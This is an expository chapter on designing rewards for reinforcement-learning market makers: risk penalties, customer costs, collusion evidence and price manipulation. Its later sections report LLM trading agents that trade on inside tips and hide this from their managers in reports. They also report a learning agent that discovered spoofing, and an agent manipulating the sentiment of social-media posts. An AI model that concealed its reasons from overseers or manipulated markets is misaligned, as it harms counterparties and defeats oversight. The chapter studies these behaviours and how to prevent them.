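A penalty protects against risks the designer has thought of and weighted correctly. In adversarial training, a second agent, the adversary, automatically searches for the market maker's weaknesses by choosing the market's parameters. The adversary's reward is the negative of the market maker's.

In Spooner and Savani's experiments, the adversary could see the market maker's position. At each of 200 steps, it set the drift of the mid-price between −5 and 5 per unit of time, the fill rate *A* between 105 and 175, and the fill decay *k* between 1.125 and 1.875. Both agents learned at the same time over a million episodes. The researchers then tested the market makers in the ordinary market, with no drift, *A* = 140 and *k* = 1.5.

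| Reward and training market | Mean profit (standard deviation) | Standard deviation of final position | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw profit, fixed parameters | 67.0 (12.0) | 7.6 | 1.42 |
| Raw profit, random parameters | 66.7 (11.8) | 7.1 | 1.36 |
| Raw profit, adversary sets *k* | 66.9 (12.7) | 7.9 | 1.45 |
| Raw profit, adversary sets drift | 65.5 (6.9) | 2.1 | 1.43 |
| Raw profit, adversary sets all three | 65.1 (6.7) | 1.9 | 1.44 |
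| Penalty of 0.001q², fixed parameters | 66.1 (7.4) | 3.0 | 1.44 |
| Penalty of 0.01q², fixed parameters | 63.4 (6.8) | 1.5 | 1.60 |

The adversary that controlled only the drift learned to push the price down when the market maker was long and up when it was short. Each unit then loses 5 × 0.005, or 0.025, per step, which is the same as a linear inventory penalty of 0.025. The market maker learned to keep its position small, although its reward was raw profit. Adversarial training produces caution only about risks that the adversary can create, so an adversary that controlled only *k* had no such effect. It made customers scarcer whatever the position was, and the market maker could not protect itself by holding less.

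Most agents trained with both an adversary and a position penalty did worse than the one trained with an adversary and raw profit. Spooner and Savani suspect that the penalty gives the adversary another way to do damage and discourages the market maker from trading. *Robust Market Making* (2025) instead trains the adversary first, then trains the market maker against the adversary's finished policy. This gives the market maker a steadier opponent, but the market maker may overfit to that opponent and remain vulnerable to others.

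Yang and Xu extended the method in September 2026 to markets where orders cluster and trades move the price. Their adversary also controls the strength of both effects, and their market maker uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of recent steps. They tested four agents in 19 markets and compared average profit in the worst tenth of runs. An agent trained by their version of the 2020 method beat one trained on random parameters in only 9 markets. Their new agent beat the first of these in all 19 markets and the second in 18.

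The first result is weaker evidence against the 2020 method than it looks. Yang and Xu's adversary chooses its parameters once per episode, so it cannot reverse the drift when the market maker's position changes sign. That reversal created the implicit penalty in the original experiment. Their randomly trained agent also encountered clustering and price impact in training, while the agent it competed with did not.

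It is also unclear why the new agent did better. It had both a stronger adversary and a memory, and Yang and Xu did not test the two separately. It also did better in the standard market, where its worst-tenth average was 14.6, against 8.2 for the 2020 method. Orders do not cluster in that market and trades have no price impact, so past events provide no useful information beyond the current position and time. Part of the gain therefore probably came from better learning in general.

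### Choosing the penalty weight

The owner's risk aversion gives a starting value for the weight on a quadratic penalty. As in the inventory models, risk aversion determines φ, the penalty per unit of time, and the weight in the reward is φ times the length of a step. In the inventory example, φ is 0.2, so steps of 0.005 give a weight of 0.001, which is one of the values that Spooner and Savani tested. Their other value, 0.01, corresponds to a risk aversion of 1.

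The designer can then calculate what the agent should learn. Far from the end of the period, and with a position limit too high to matter, the best policy under a quadratic penalty shifts both quotes by approximately

*√[ e·φ/(kA) ]*

per unit held, where *e* is about 2.718. The total spread is 2/*k* plus the same amount.

| Weight per step | Theoretical shift per unit | Theoretical spread | Trained agent's average spread |
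|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.49 | 1.60 |

All three trained agents quoted 0.06 to 0.11 too wide, an error that would have been hard to detect from their profits. A market maker rewarded on raw profit can earn at most 2*A*/(*ek*), or 68.7, on average in this market, and the agent trained on that reward earned 67.0. Widening the spread from 1.33 to 1.60 would reduce such a market maker's profit by less than 2%, although each customer would pay 20% more. A reviewer checking for a badly trained policy should therefore compare the quotes themselves, at several positions and times, rather than rely on profit.

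The same results support the conversion from risk aversion to weight. An owner with a risk aversion of 0.1 values an agent at its mean profit minus 0.05 times the variance. By this measure, the agents with weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 are worth about 59.8, 63.4 and 61.1, so the weight calculated for this owner, 0.001, is the best of the three. For an owner with a risk aversion of 1, the best weight is 0.01, also as calculated. The test is coarse because it uses only three weights, but a designer can repeat it with more.

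Raising the weight further would help little. The number of customers is random, so even a market maker that never held a position for long would have a standard deviation of profit of about 6 in this market, and no position penalty can remove that variation.

Owners who cannot state their risk aversion can choose from a set of trained agents. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with ten values, from 0 to 100, of a coefficient that sets how strongly inventory affects the reward. The thesis also treats profit and inventory as separate objectives and looks for the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both. The owner can then see how much profit they would give up for each reduction in inventory before choosing a weight.

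Before lowering the position penalty for a trained agent that does not trade at all, the designer should check that some quote would break even. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's model, a quote far enough from the mid-price is always worth posting, so an inactive agent there has failed to learn.

### Whose risk the terms reduce

All of these terms protect the agent's owner, and customers may benefit or lose as a side effect. In Spooner and Savani's market, the drift adversary and the penalty of 0.01 produced almost the same risk, with standard deviations of 6.9 and 6.8. But the average spread was 1.43 with the adversary and 1.60 with the penalty. Since a customer pays half the spread on each trade, the penalty cost customers about 0.09 more per trade.

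A position penalty also does little to stop an agent from moving prices. The spoofer in the opening section would receive the same penalty per step as the agent that served customers, because each held a single unit. The designer has to test separately whether an agent with a well-chosen penalty treats other traders acceptably, by measuring what happens to them.

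## Measuring what the agent's profit costs its counterparties

An agent can hold small positions, adjust its quotes as the theory prescribes and still make its money unfairly. Its counterparties' losses alone don't prove unfairness, because every customer who pays a spread loses something, and even an ideal market maker in Glosten and Milgrom's market takes money from noise traders. A reviewer has to find out how much of the loss went to covering the agent's own costs.

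A workable definition of exploitation for reward design covers overcharging and misusing information. An agent overcharges if it makes trading more expensive for others than its own risks and its losses to informed traders justify. It misuses information if it profits from something it has no right to use, such as a client's confidential order or an inside tip.

In the information example, the competitive half-spread is 0.20, so an agent that charges 0.30 overcharges by 0.10. An informed trader in the same market gains 0.80 on every trade. That gain is a fair return if the trader worked out the asset's value through research, but it comes from misusing information if the trader read the value in a stolen report. Measuring counterparties' costs can therefore show overcharging, but detecting misuse requires a record of the agent's inputs, because the trades are the same in both cases.

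### Whether anticipating orders is ordinary competition

The definition is hardest to apply to order anticipation, for example when a trader notices that an investor is buying a large amount in small pieces, buys before the investor has finished, and sells to the investor at a higher price.

Critics say this costs large investors money. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) describes one way this could happen, in which fast market makers detect signs of an incoming order and reprice their standing quotes before it arrives. The paper cites Warren Buffett's view that fast traders had made big orders more expensive, although small investors had never been better off. Malinova and Park (2020), in *'Sniping' in Fragmented Markets*, found that trades brokers had to split across several exchanges moved prices twice as much as trades on a single exchange. The effect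 was concentrated in trades that other traders immediately followed with aggressive orders, and a group of 14 traders placed most of those orders. A change in market organisation that limited how fast the group could react provided evidence that the group was causing the extra price impact.

Defenders reply that anticipation is ordinary competition, because the agent studies data open to any trader and its early purchases move the price towards where demand would have taken it anyway. Anticipation may even help the investor. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) argue that splitting an order reveals the investor's intentions over time, which helps people who want the opposite trade find the order. In the model of *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders* (2024), fast traders who predict a large order more accurately may supply more liquidity to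 it and so raise the large trader's profit, but only if there is plenty of other fast trading to conceal the order. Where there is little, better predictions force the large trader to trade more cautiously.

Much of the disagreement arises because an anticipating agent can trade in either direction. Selling to a large buyer lowers the buyer's costs, while buying ahead of the buyer raises them. Under the definition above, an agent that raises its ask because it expects more buying does not overcharge, as long as the increase only covers its expected loss on the sale. Buying ahead does not protect the agent from any loss, so whatever it adds to the investor's costs counts as an overcharge. A designer who considers all anticipation from public data fair would exclude that cost and test only for misuse of information.

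### Effective spread, realised spread and price impact

To find an overcharge, a reviewer needs to split what customers pay into the part that covers informed trading and the part that the market maker keeps. Let *p* be the price of a trade, *m* the mid-price just before it and *m′* the mid-price a fixed time later. Let *D* be +1 if the customer buys and −1 if the customer sells. Then

*effective spread = 2D(p − m)*

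*price impact = 2D(m′ − m)*

*realised spread = 2D(p − m′)*.

The effective spread is the customer's cost relative to the mid-price, and the price impact is how far the price then moves in the customer's favour. The market maker keeps the difference, which is the realised spread. Each measure includes a factor of 2 to make it comparable with a quoted spread, so half the realised spread is the market maker's markout.

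Suppose a customer buys at 100.10 when the mid-price is 100.00, and five minutes later the mid-price is 100.06. The effective spread is 0.20, the price impact is 0.12 and the realised spread is 0.08. The market maker has kept 0.04 on the unit it sold. If its inventory risk and running costs justify only 0.03, the market maker has overcharged the customer by 0.01. As with markouts, only an average over many trades is informative.

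In the information example, the competitive quotes give an effective spread of 0.40. Measured against the asset's final value, the average price impact is also 0.40, so the realised spread is zero. At quotes of 99.70 and 100.30, the effective spread rises to 0.60 and the price impact stays at 0.40. The realised spread is then 0.20, or 0.10 a side, which is the markup. Since price impact can justify a wide effective spread, the realised spread is a better indicator of an overcharge, provided the agent has not been moving the mid-price itself.

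### Slippage, and why profit does not measure it

The effective spread compares each trade with the mid-price at that moment, so it misses the cost of a price that rises while an investor is still buying. Slippage includes this cost because it compares the average price paid with the mid-price when the order began. Suppose an investor buys 300 units in three equal pieces, at mid-prices of 100.00, 100.04 and 100.08, and pays a half-spread of 0.02 each time. The average price is 100.06, so slippage is 0.06, or 6 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The half-spread accounts for 2 basis points and the rising mid-price for the other 4.

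The price may have risen because of the order itself, because other traders anticipated it, or by chance. In a simulator, the reviewer can isolate the agent's contribution by running the same order many times with and without the agent. The table gives hypothetical results for this order.

| Who else is in the market | Their profit | Investor's slippage (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traders only | – | 6 |
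| An agent that buys 100 units first | 5.00 | 8 |
| An agent that sells the investor all 300 units | 12.00 | 3 |
| A benchmark market maker that sells the investor all 300 units | 9.00 | 2 |

The agent that buys ahead of the investor pays 100.02 per unit, pushes up the investor's average price by 0.02 and sells its 100 units to the investor at 100.07. The investor pays 6.00 more in total, of which the agent gets 5.00 and other sellers get 1.00. The agent that supplies the whole order sells at 100.03 and replaces the units at 99.99 by buying from people in a hurry to sell. It makes more than twice as much profit as the first agent, yet the investor's costs fall by half. An agent trades with many people, so its profit isn't necessarily this investor's loss, and designers have to measure the two separately.

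The agent's measured effect on the investor also depends on the comparison. The benchmark market maker would have sold the same units at 100.02, so the agent has overcharged the investor by 3.00. Comparing the agent with a market without it would miss this overcharge and make the agent seem purely helpful for filling the order.

### A market maker that was told about the order

Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, measured both quantities for a trained agent. They wanted to reproduce how fast traders profit from slower investors' split orders. In their simulated order book, orders cluster and prices respond to the agents' actions. One program carries out a split order at about one unit per second, posting limit orders and switching to market orders when it falls behind schedule. The market-making agent uses one neural network to decide when to act and another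 to decide what to do. It can only post or cancel limit orders at the best prices.

The first agent tested knew nothing about split orders. Trading alone, it had an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 129, which is meaningful only inside the simulator. With a small, slow order in the market, the ratio was 58.74 when the order was to buy and 4.44 when it was to sell. With an order trading 1.8 times as much as everyone else combined, the ratio fell below −90 for both buying and selling.

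Next, they trained an agent whose observations included a flag set to 1 during a buy order, −1 during a sell order and 0 otherwise. They also made the market 40 times busier, so the split order was only about 4.5% of the other volume. The order started halfway through the agent's 300 seconds of trading. After 140 training episodes, they tested the agent on 20 buy orders and 20 sell orders.

| | Buy orders | Sell orders |
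|---|---|---|
| Agent's Sharpe ratio before the order | 39.63 | 38.18 |
| Agent's Sharpe ratio during the order | 150.43 | −4.96 |
| Investor's slippage with the agent (basis points) | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| Investor's slippage without the agent (basis points) | 7.05 | 10.36 |

The agent did best when the investor's slippage was lowest, and slippage in both directions was lower with the agent than without it. This is evidence against the idea that the agent profited at the investor's expense. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to stabilise prices.

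The results don't show that the agent learned to anticipate orders. Its median position was 6 units during buy orders, 4 during sell orders and 0 at other times. An agent that expected a sell order to push the price down would have gone short. This agent had apparently learned to hold more whenever the flag was on, largely regardless of the order's direction. A long position gains when a buy order raises the price and loses when a sell order lowers it, which could explain the Sharpe ratios without any skill. It might also explain the slippage, since a market maker with units to sell is more useful to a buyer than to a seller. Longer training did not help. After 246 episodes, the median position was 2 units during both buy and sell orders, so the researchers tested the earlier version.

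Part of the fall in slippage probably comes from the test design. The order without the agent ran for 300 seconds, but the order with the agent started at second 150, so it seems to have run for only half as long. In this simulator, an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of the quantity traded, so halving the order would cut slippage by about 30%, to 5.0 for buying and 7.3 for selling. That leaves most of the fall unexplained, but the paper gives no margins of error and reports only 20 tests in each direction.

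Two features of the set-up also made harm less likely. The agent could not send market orders, so it could not buy ahead aggressively. And the comparison market contained no trained market maker, so almost any agent that added orders at the best prices would have looked helpful. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent overcharged relative to a benchmark market maker. It also doesn't show whether an agent could detect a split order by itself, because this one was given a flag that was always correct.

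### Real order books in Amsterdam

Evidence from a real exchange is less reassuring. *Anonymity, Signaling, and Collusion in Limit Order Books* (Cartea, Chang and Graumans, 2025) uses data from Euronext Amsterdam that identify who placed each order. The study covers all 367 exchange-traded funds listed there in January 2022, with 390,628 transactions worth about €3.2 billion, according to *Study: Market 'Collusion' in ETF Trades on Euro Exchange* (Flood, 2025). Traders on the exchange cannot see whose orders are in the book, but market makers can recognise each other by order size because they post much larger orders than retail investors do.

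Market makers snipe a limit order when they trade against it within milliseconds. Among orders that improved on the best price, they were more than 2,000 times as likely to snipe one from a retail investor as a similar one from another market maker. Cartea, Chang and Graumans built a model with a competitive outcome and a collusive one. According to their abstract, which Humbert Q. (2025) reposted in *The anonymity of limit orders*, the data fit the collusive outcome, in which market makers use large orders as a signal to avoid sniping each other.

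Some of the cost falls on people who never trade with the retail investor. Suppose market makers quote 99.90 and 100.10, and a retail investor offers to buy at 100.05. A market maker immediately sells to the investor at that price, so the investor pays no more than they chose to. But the next person in a hurry to sell gets 99.90 instead of 100.05. A reviewer who measured only the retail investor's slippage would miss that seller's loss of 0.15.

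The Association of Proprietary Traders, which represents market makers, rejects the finding. It told Flood that large quotes on both sides of the book are normal and easy to recognise. It argues that retail investors are more likely to want immediate execution, while market makers calculate their own values for a fund and are more sensitive to price. This plausibly explains some of the gap, because a carefully priced order offers a rival little profit. Cartea said his team had considered other explanations and none could fully account for the pattern. The evidence is consistent with collusion but doesn't prove it.

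Jafree and colleagues cite this research as an example of what they set out to reproduce, but their simulation tests something else. They studied a large split order and an agent with a flag, whereas the market makers in Amsterdam targeted small orders, which they could recognise from order sizes alone. The mild result in the simulator therefore does not contradict the finding from the exchange.

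### When the agent has the inside information

An agent may also receive information that it must not use. Ren and colleagues summarise the best-known experiment on this, which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran in 2023. GPT-4, then a leading language model, played a trading agent under pressure to perform and received an inside tip. In most runs it used the tip, and it usually concealed this in its report to its manager. The firmest ban on illegal trading nearly eliminated the behaviour.

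In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on seven later models with publicly available weights. The tip concerned a merger, and the public recommendation was to hold the share. They varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the kind of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68.2%. In each team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third decided. After trading on the tip, both single agents and teams hid the reason about 91% of the time.

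Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, reduced these rates to 24% for single agents and 37% for teams. In a further stage, a smaller model that had already received honesty training guided the larger one. Together, the two stages reduced the share of runs in which teams traded on the tip, hid it and kept up the deception under direct questioning from 62% to 15%. Another AI model judged the answers, and the models tested, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, are well behind the best ones at the end of 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current leading model would behave.

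Researchers disagree about what the concealment means. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that the scenario in effect tells the model to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and asks whether its behaviour should count as deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested this on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. When the manager did not already know about the tip, Gemma's preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher, so the chance to mislead somebody did affect the answer. But the effect nearly vanished when the question was phrased negatively. Giving the models a concealment strategy raised the preference far more than giving them only a goal and a motive, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that such experiments cannot show that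 the deceptive goal is the model's own.

The agent's motive matters less to a trading firm than the trade itself, because whoever sold shares to the agent before the merger announcement lost the same amount whether the model was scheming or role-playing. The experiments do show that an agent's report is poor evidence of what it knew, so the firm has to log every message and data feed that reached the agent before each order.

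### A reward term for what customers pay

The designer can subtract customers' costs from the agent's reward, but the obvious version backfires. Take a risk-neutral market maker with no position, facing the fill decay *k* of 1.5 from the inventory example. After each fill, the price moves against it by ξ. Suppose the designer subtracts η times the part of the half-spread δ that exceeds an allowance *b*. The agent then maximises

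*exp(−kδ)·[δ − ξ − η·max(0, δ − b)]*.

If η is below 1 and the best quote lies beyond the allowance, that quote is

*δ = 1/k + ξ + η(ξ − b)/(1 − η)*.

Without a penalty, the last term disappears. With one, the quote narrows only if the allowance is larger than the adverse price move.

| Rule | Half-spread when ξ = 0.20 | Half-spread when ξ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Half of the whole half-spread | 1.07 | 1.37 |
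| Half of any excess over 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| All of any excess over 0.30 | 0.30 | No quote |
| Hard cap at 0.30 | 0.30 | No quote |

A penalty on the whole half-spread works like a sales tax, taking a share of the agent's income but none of its losses to informed traders. The agent therefore raises its price and serves 26% fewer customers when ξ is 0.20. A penalty on all of the half-spread above the allowance gives the agent no reason to charge more than the allowance. But if more informed trading raises ξ to 0.35, the agent loses money at every quote, and its best response is to refuse service, because customers who can't trade generate no penalty.

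The allowance therefore has to follow the competitive benchmark as conditions change and cover inventory risk as well as adverse selection. The designer should estimate it from other traders' fills, because an agent could otherwise get a larger allowance by making its own fills look worse. Penalising the agent for an investor's slippage is even harder. The designer has to simulate each order with and without the agent to measure how much slippage the agent added, and random price moves will be much larger than the difference in any single run.

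### A hard constraint

A cap on the half-spread is easier to check than a penalty and needs no weight, but it reduces trading. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, imposed hard limits on the orders of a language model acting as a market maker and found that the volume it both bought and sold fell by about 15%. Their limits applied to the orders themselves, not to customers' costs, so the figure is only an indication of how much a cap might reduce trading.

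An agent can also break few rules while providing little service. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as traders under rules such as daily price limits. Among the models with complete results, GPT-6 Astra had the smallest share of rejected orders, at 8.9%, but it submitted no orders in 42.5% of sessions. Claude Fable had 11.5% of its orders rejected and was inactive in only 10.7% of sessions. The comparison does not show that the rules caused the inactivity, because the models never traded without them. Still, ranking the two on violations alone would have favoured the model that was inactive more often. Alongside any measure of cost, a reviewer should report how often the agent quotes, how much it trades and how many customers leave without trading.

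Limits on single trades miss harm that builds up over several. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated exchange in which a safeguard checked each request from ten language-model agents with assigned roles, some of them manipulative. The safeguard blocked some requests, but a scheme to promote a token and then sell it could continue through messages and later trades. Li and colleagues reserve their highest level of evidence for cases where the reviewer can attribute another participant's loss, or trouble selling, to the scheme. For order anticipation, the equivalent would be to limit the investor's slippage over the whole order, relative to the benchmark market maker. Training programs often enforce such an average limit by raising a penalty whenever the agent exceeds it, so it can lead to the same refusal of service.

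### Removing the information

The designer can also keep forbidden information from the agent. In Jafree and colleagues' simulator, this would mean deleting the flag. For a language-model agent, it means filtering messages and documents before they reach the model.

Exchanges have tried something similar by hiding who is trading. Friederich and Payne, in *Trading anonymity and order anticipation*, found that full anonymity greatly improved liquidity and reduced traders' costs. Only traders with large market shares benefited, as one would expect if rivals had been using broker names to predict large orders. Meling (2017), in *Anonymous trading in equities*, found that anonymity on the Oslo exchange reduced spreads by 40% and increased trading volume by more than 50%, mostly because institutional investors traded more. Meling suggests instead that informed traders may supply more liquidity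 when nobody can identify them.

Removing information from the agent's inputs also removes any useful service that information made possible. An agent that does not know about a large buy order can't prepare to sell to it. A designer can measure this loss by training one agent with the input and one without, then comparing the agents' profits and the investors' slippage. Removal may also fail because the agent can infer the information from its other inputs, as the Amsterdam market makers did when they worked out from order sizes what the exchange had hidden. The designer can check for this by training a separate model to predict the forbidden information from the agent's remaining inputs. If that model succeeds, the agent could learn to do the same.

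Withholding information from an agent does not prevent overcharging, since the agent can post a wide quote without inside information. For inside tips, though, withholding is safer than a penalty, because an agent trained for profit will learn to use any tip worth more than the penalty. If a tip is worth 0.80 per unit and the penalty is 0.50, the agent still gains 0.30 per unit by using it.

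## Preventing the agent from learning to manipulate prices

Manipulating a price means distorting it, or distorting what other traders believe about it, to profit from the distortion. A market maker in Avellaneda and Stoikov's model cannot do this because its orders never move the mid-price. The risk arises when prices respond to the agent's orders.

### Valuing a position at a price the agent can move

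Suppose an agent holds 1,000 units at the end of an episode, and its reward values them at the mid-price. Pushing the mid-price up by 0.05 just before the end adds 50 to the agent's reward but nothing to the real value of its position. Without discounting, a push that reverses before the end adds nothing to the total reward, because the gains and losses cancel. With discounting, an early push can raise the total reward even if it reverses.

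Pushing the price up costs the agent money. Say the half-spread is 0.10 and every unit bought or sold moves the mid-price by 0.0005. The agent has to buy 100 units to raise the mid-price by 0.05, and it pays an average of 0.125 per unit above the original mid-price. The net effect on the reward depends on how the designer values the 1,100 units the agent now holds.

| Value of the final position | Effect of the push on the reward |
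|---|---|
| Mid-price | +42.50 |
| Best standing offer to buy | +32.50 |
| Proceeds of selling every unit, including the fall in price | −20.00 |

Valuing the position at the best offer to buy charges the agent for the spread, but that offer rises with the mid-price, so the agent keeps most of the gain. Only the last method removes it. Li and colleagues used a rougher safeguard in their simulated exchange, where agents could create their own tokens. They limited the reported value of a token holding according to how much money was available to buy the token, so agents could not report unlimited wealth in a token hardly anyone would buy.

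Using liquidation value does not remove the profit an agent makes when others trade with it at the false price. The spoofer in the opening section sold its unit for 100.30 in cash, so it had no inventory left to value. Its profit came from the buyer, and a reward based on cash counts that profit in full.

### When a round trip can pay for itself

In the last row of the table, the agent loses exactly the spread on 100 units bought and sold. Moving the price costs it nothing extra because its sales undo the effect of its purchases. This result depends on the shape of the price impact, and with other shapes an agent can profit just by buying and then selling.

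Suppose trading at a rate of *v* units per second moves the price by *f(v)* per second, up for purchases and down for sales, and the effect is permanent. An agent buys *Q* units at rate *v₁* and then sells them at rate *v₂*. Buying takes *Q/v₁* seconds and raises the price by *Q·f(v₁)/v₁*, so the average purchase price is half that amount above the starting price. Selling lowers the price by *Q·f(v₂)/v₂*, so the average sale price is half of that amount below the peak. Before the spread, the expected profit is

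*(Q²/2) × [ f(v₁)/v₁ − f(v₂)/v₂ ]*.

This is zero for every pair of speeds only if *f(v)/v* is constant, meaning impact is proportional to the trading rate. Huberman and Stanzl (2004) proved more generally in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* that if permanent impact does not change over time, it must be linear to rule out round trips with a positive expected profit. Kyle's model meets this condition because each unit traded moves the price by the same λ. If the slope changes during the day, even linear impact can allow a profitable round trip.

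If impact instead grows with the square root of the trading rate, *f(v)* = 0.01·√*v*, buying 100 units at one per second raises the price by 1.00, and selling them at four per second lowers it by only 0.50. The agent pays an average of 0.50 above the starting price, receives an average of 0.75 above it, and makes 25 before the spread. A simulator with this rule lets an agent profit from its own price impact, and an agent trained there will probably learn to do so.

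Large orders in real markets move prices less than proportionately, but much of the effect fades. *No-Dynamic-Arbitrage and Market Impact* (Gatheral, 2010) derives how quickly it must fade to leave no profitable round trip. If impact fades exponentially, it must still be linear in the trading rate *v*. If impact is proportional to *v^δ* and fades with elapsed time τ as *τ^(−γ)*, ruling out profitable round trips requires γ + δ to be at least 1 and γ to be at least about 0.415. Here γ is a fading rate, not risk aversion. With square-root impact, γ must therefore be at least 0.5, which means that at least half of the remaining effect disappears each time the elapsed time quadruples.

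Before training the agent, the designer can run simple round trips through the simulator at various speeds and sizes. If any of them makes money on average after the spread, the agent's profit may come from a fault in the simulator. A simulator that passes this test may still allow manipulation, because the theorems cover only a fixed response to completed trades. They do not cover orders the agent cancels, which can move the price without costing anything, or traders who change their behaviour after seeing the price move.

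### An agent that found spoofing on its own

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard modelled spoofing as the choice of a reward-maximising trader in *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015). In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd asked whether an agent trained only for profit would discover spoofing.

Byrd's simulated market contains 500 traders who bid quite randomly around a private estimate of the asset's value, 500 who trade when the price departs from a similar estimate, and ten fast traders who predict short-term price moves from the order book. Only the fast traders treat standing orders as a sign of demand, so only they can be deceived. A program written to spoof this market made large profits at their expense over simulated trading days. The other thousand traders gained slightly, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

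The learning agent used Q-learning. Its inputs were seven yes-or-no variables, such as whether it held shares and whether it had unfilled orders. It chose among six actions: buy at once, place an order to buy slightly below the market, refresh that order, cancel, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss in dollars when it closed a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The reward excluded gains and losses on open positions, so the agent could not profit from a false valuation of them. In each experiment, the agent trained for ten market days, and Byrd then tested it on ten more.

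The agent learned to spoof despite a charge for each message, and for most order sizes it earned more than a program written to spoof. Its average daily profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997, depending on the size of its standing orders. An otherwise similar agent that could not place or cancel standing orders made $405.

The task made spoofing easy for the agent to find, although nobody steered it towards spoofing. Byrd had first checked that a spoofing rule and an honest rule, both handwritten using the same questions and actions, could each make a profit. The agent only had to discover which action was profitable in each situation. An agent that freely chooses every price and size has far more options to search through, but also more ways to manipulate prices.

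### Training with a spoofing recogniser

Spoofing is hard to forbid with a simple rule because each step is legal by itself. Byrd therefore trained a recogniser, a neural network that scores how closely a sequence of orders resembles spoofing, from 0 to 1. The training data came from the simulator, where Byrd knew which trader was the spoofer. Byrd split every trader's record into runs of 20 actions and labelled them, which gave 2.6 million examples, 3.2% of them spoofing.

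The final recogniser used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On roughly 520,000 examples kept back for testing, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms. This is excellent accuracy, but for one spoofing program in one simulated market. The population included no dedicated market maker, and the recogniser might mistake an honest one for a spoofer, because honest market makers cancel orders all day to avoid leaving out-of-date quotes in the book. Even with the same error rates, if only one sequence in 100,000 were spoofing, the recogniser would raise about seven false alarms for every true one.

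Byrd used the score θ in two ways. The first changes the reward. When the agent closes a profitable position, it receives

*profit × (1 − θ)*.

The second method changes how the agent chooses an action. The agent normally picks an action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is its estimate of the action's value. Byrd multiplied *Q* by 1 − θ, with θ calculated as if the agent had already taken that action.

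The results below are daily averages in dollars. The last column is the total loss of all ten fast traders, calculated from Byrd's averages for the group.

| Experimental trader | Recogniser score | Its own profit | Fast traders' combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 0.000 | 517 | 12,901 |
| Learning agent without standing orders or cancellations | 0.000 | 405 | 13,861 |
| Learning agent, no guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | 7,024,001 |
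| Learning agent, adjusted reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | 786,052 |
| Learning agent, adjusted actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | 767,746 |

The unguided agent's profit figure is for its largest order size, while its score is an average over all sizes. The fast traders lost more than a hundred times what this agent earned, and nearly all of the difference went to the thousand other traders. A fine equal to the agent's profit would therefore be far smaller than the fast traders' losses.

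Guidance cut the fast traders' losses by about 89%. Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned good profits without learning to spoof, but counts only a high recogniser score as spoofing. With the adjusted actions, the agent still made 54 times as much as the agent that could not cancel orders, and the fast traders lost 55 times as much to it as to that agent. Byrd attributes this to the guided agents making good use of their wider choice of actions, but they may also have been misleading the fast traders in ways that the recogniser did not score.

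The agents' losses favour Byrd's reading. The unguided agent had rare but enormous losses, probably when another trader filled orders it had meant to cancel, and the guided agents had no such losses. A reviewer could test this reading by repeating the run with the agent's unfilled orders hidden from the other traders. If the profit collapsed, it had come from their reaction to those orders. In another run, the simulator could fill more of the agent's standing orders, which would hurt a spoofer but suit an honest market maker, who wants fills at its quoted prices.

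Both formulas have weaknesses that a designer should fix before copying them. The adjusted reward shrinks a spoofing profit but never turns it into a loss. The handwritten spoofing rule's average score of 0.842 would leave it about $7,700 of its $48,627 daily profit, still fifteen times as much as the honest rule earned. The spoofing rule would earn less than the honest one only if its score exceeded 0.989 when the position closed. Subtracting a penalty larger than the possible gain would be safer.

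When the estimated values are negative, the formula for actions can make a suspicious action more likely instead of less. Suppose one action has a recogniser score of 0.9 and another has a score of zero. If their values are 3 and 1, the adjustment lowers the probability of the suspicious action from 88% to 33%. If their values are −3 and −1, it raises that probability from 12% to 67%, because multiplying −3 by 0.1 gives −0.3, which is higher than −1. Ruling out every action above a chosen score avoids this problem.

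### Influencing other traders through posts

An agent that can publish text has another way to influence prices. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning agent control of a language model that wrote posts for a simulated social media feed.

About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 for its supposed opinion of the company. A small Llama model then wrote a post expressing that opinion, based on recent orders and any information it had about the company. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. A second trader read a sample of the feed about once a minute, used another model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, and traded assuming the price would follow the sentiment of the posts. The rest of the market consisted of real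 Nasdaq orders, replayed through an exchange where the agent's orders could affect the price.

Byrd found that the agent learned to raise its total reward and profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. The trading agent chose which opinion to express, and the prompt instructed the language model to express it, so the language model did not choose to deceive anyone. The opinion affected the agent's reward only through its influence on the other trader, so training for profit gave the agent no incentive to be sincere.

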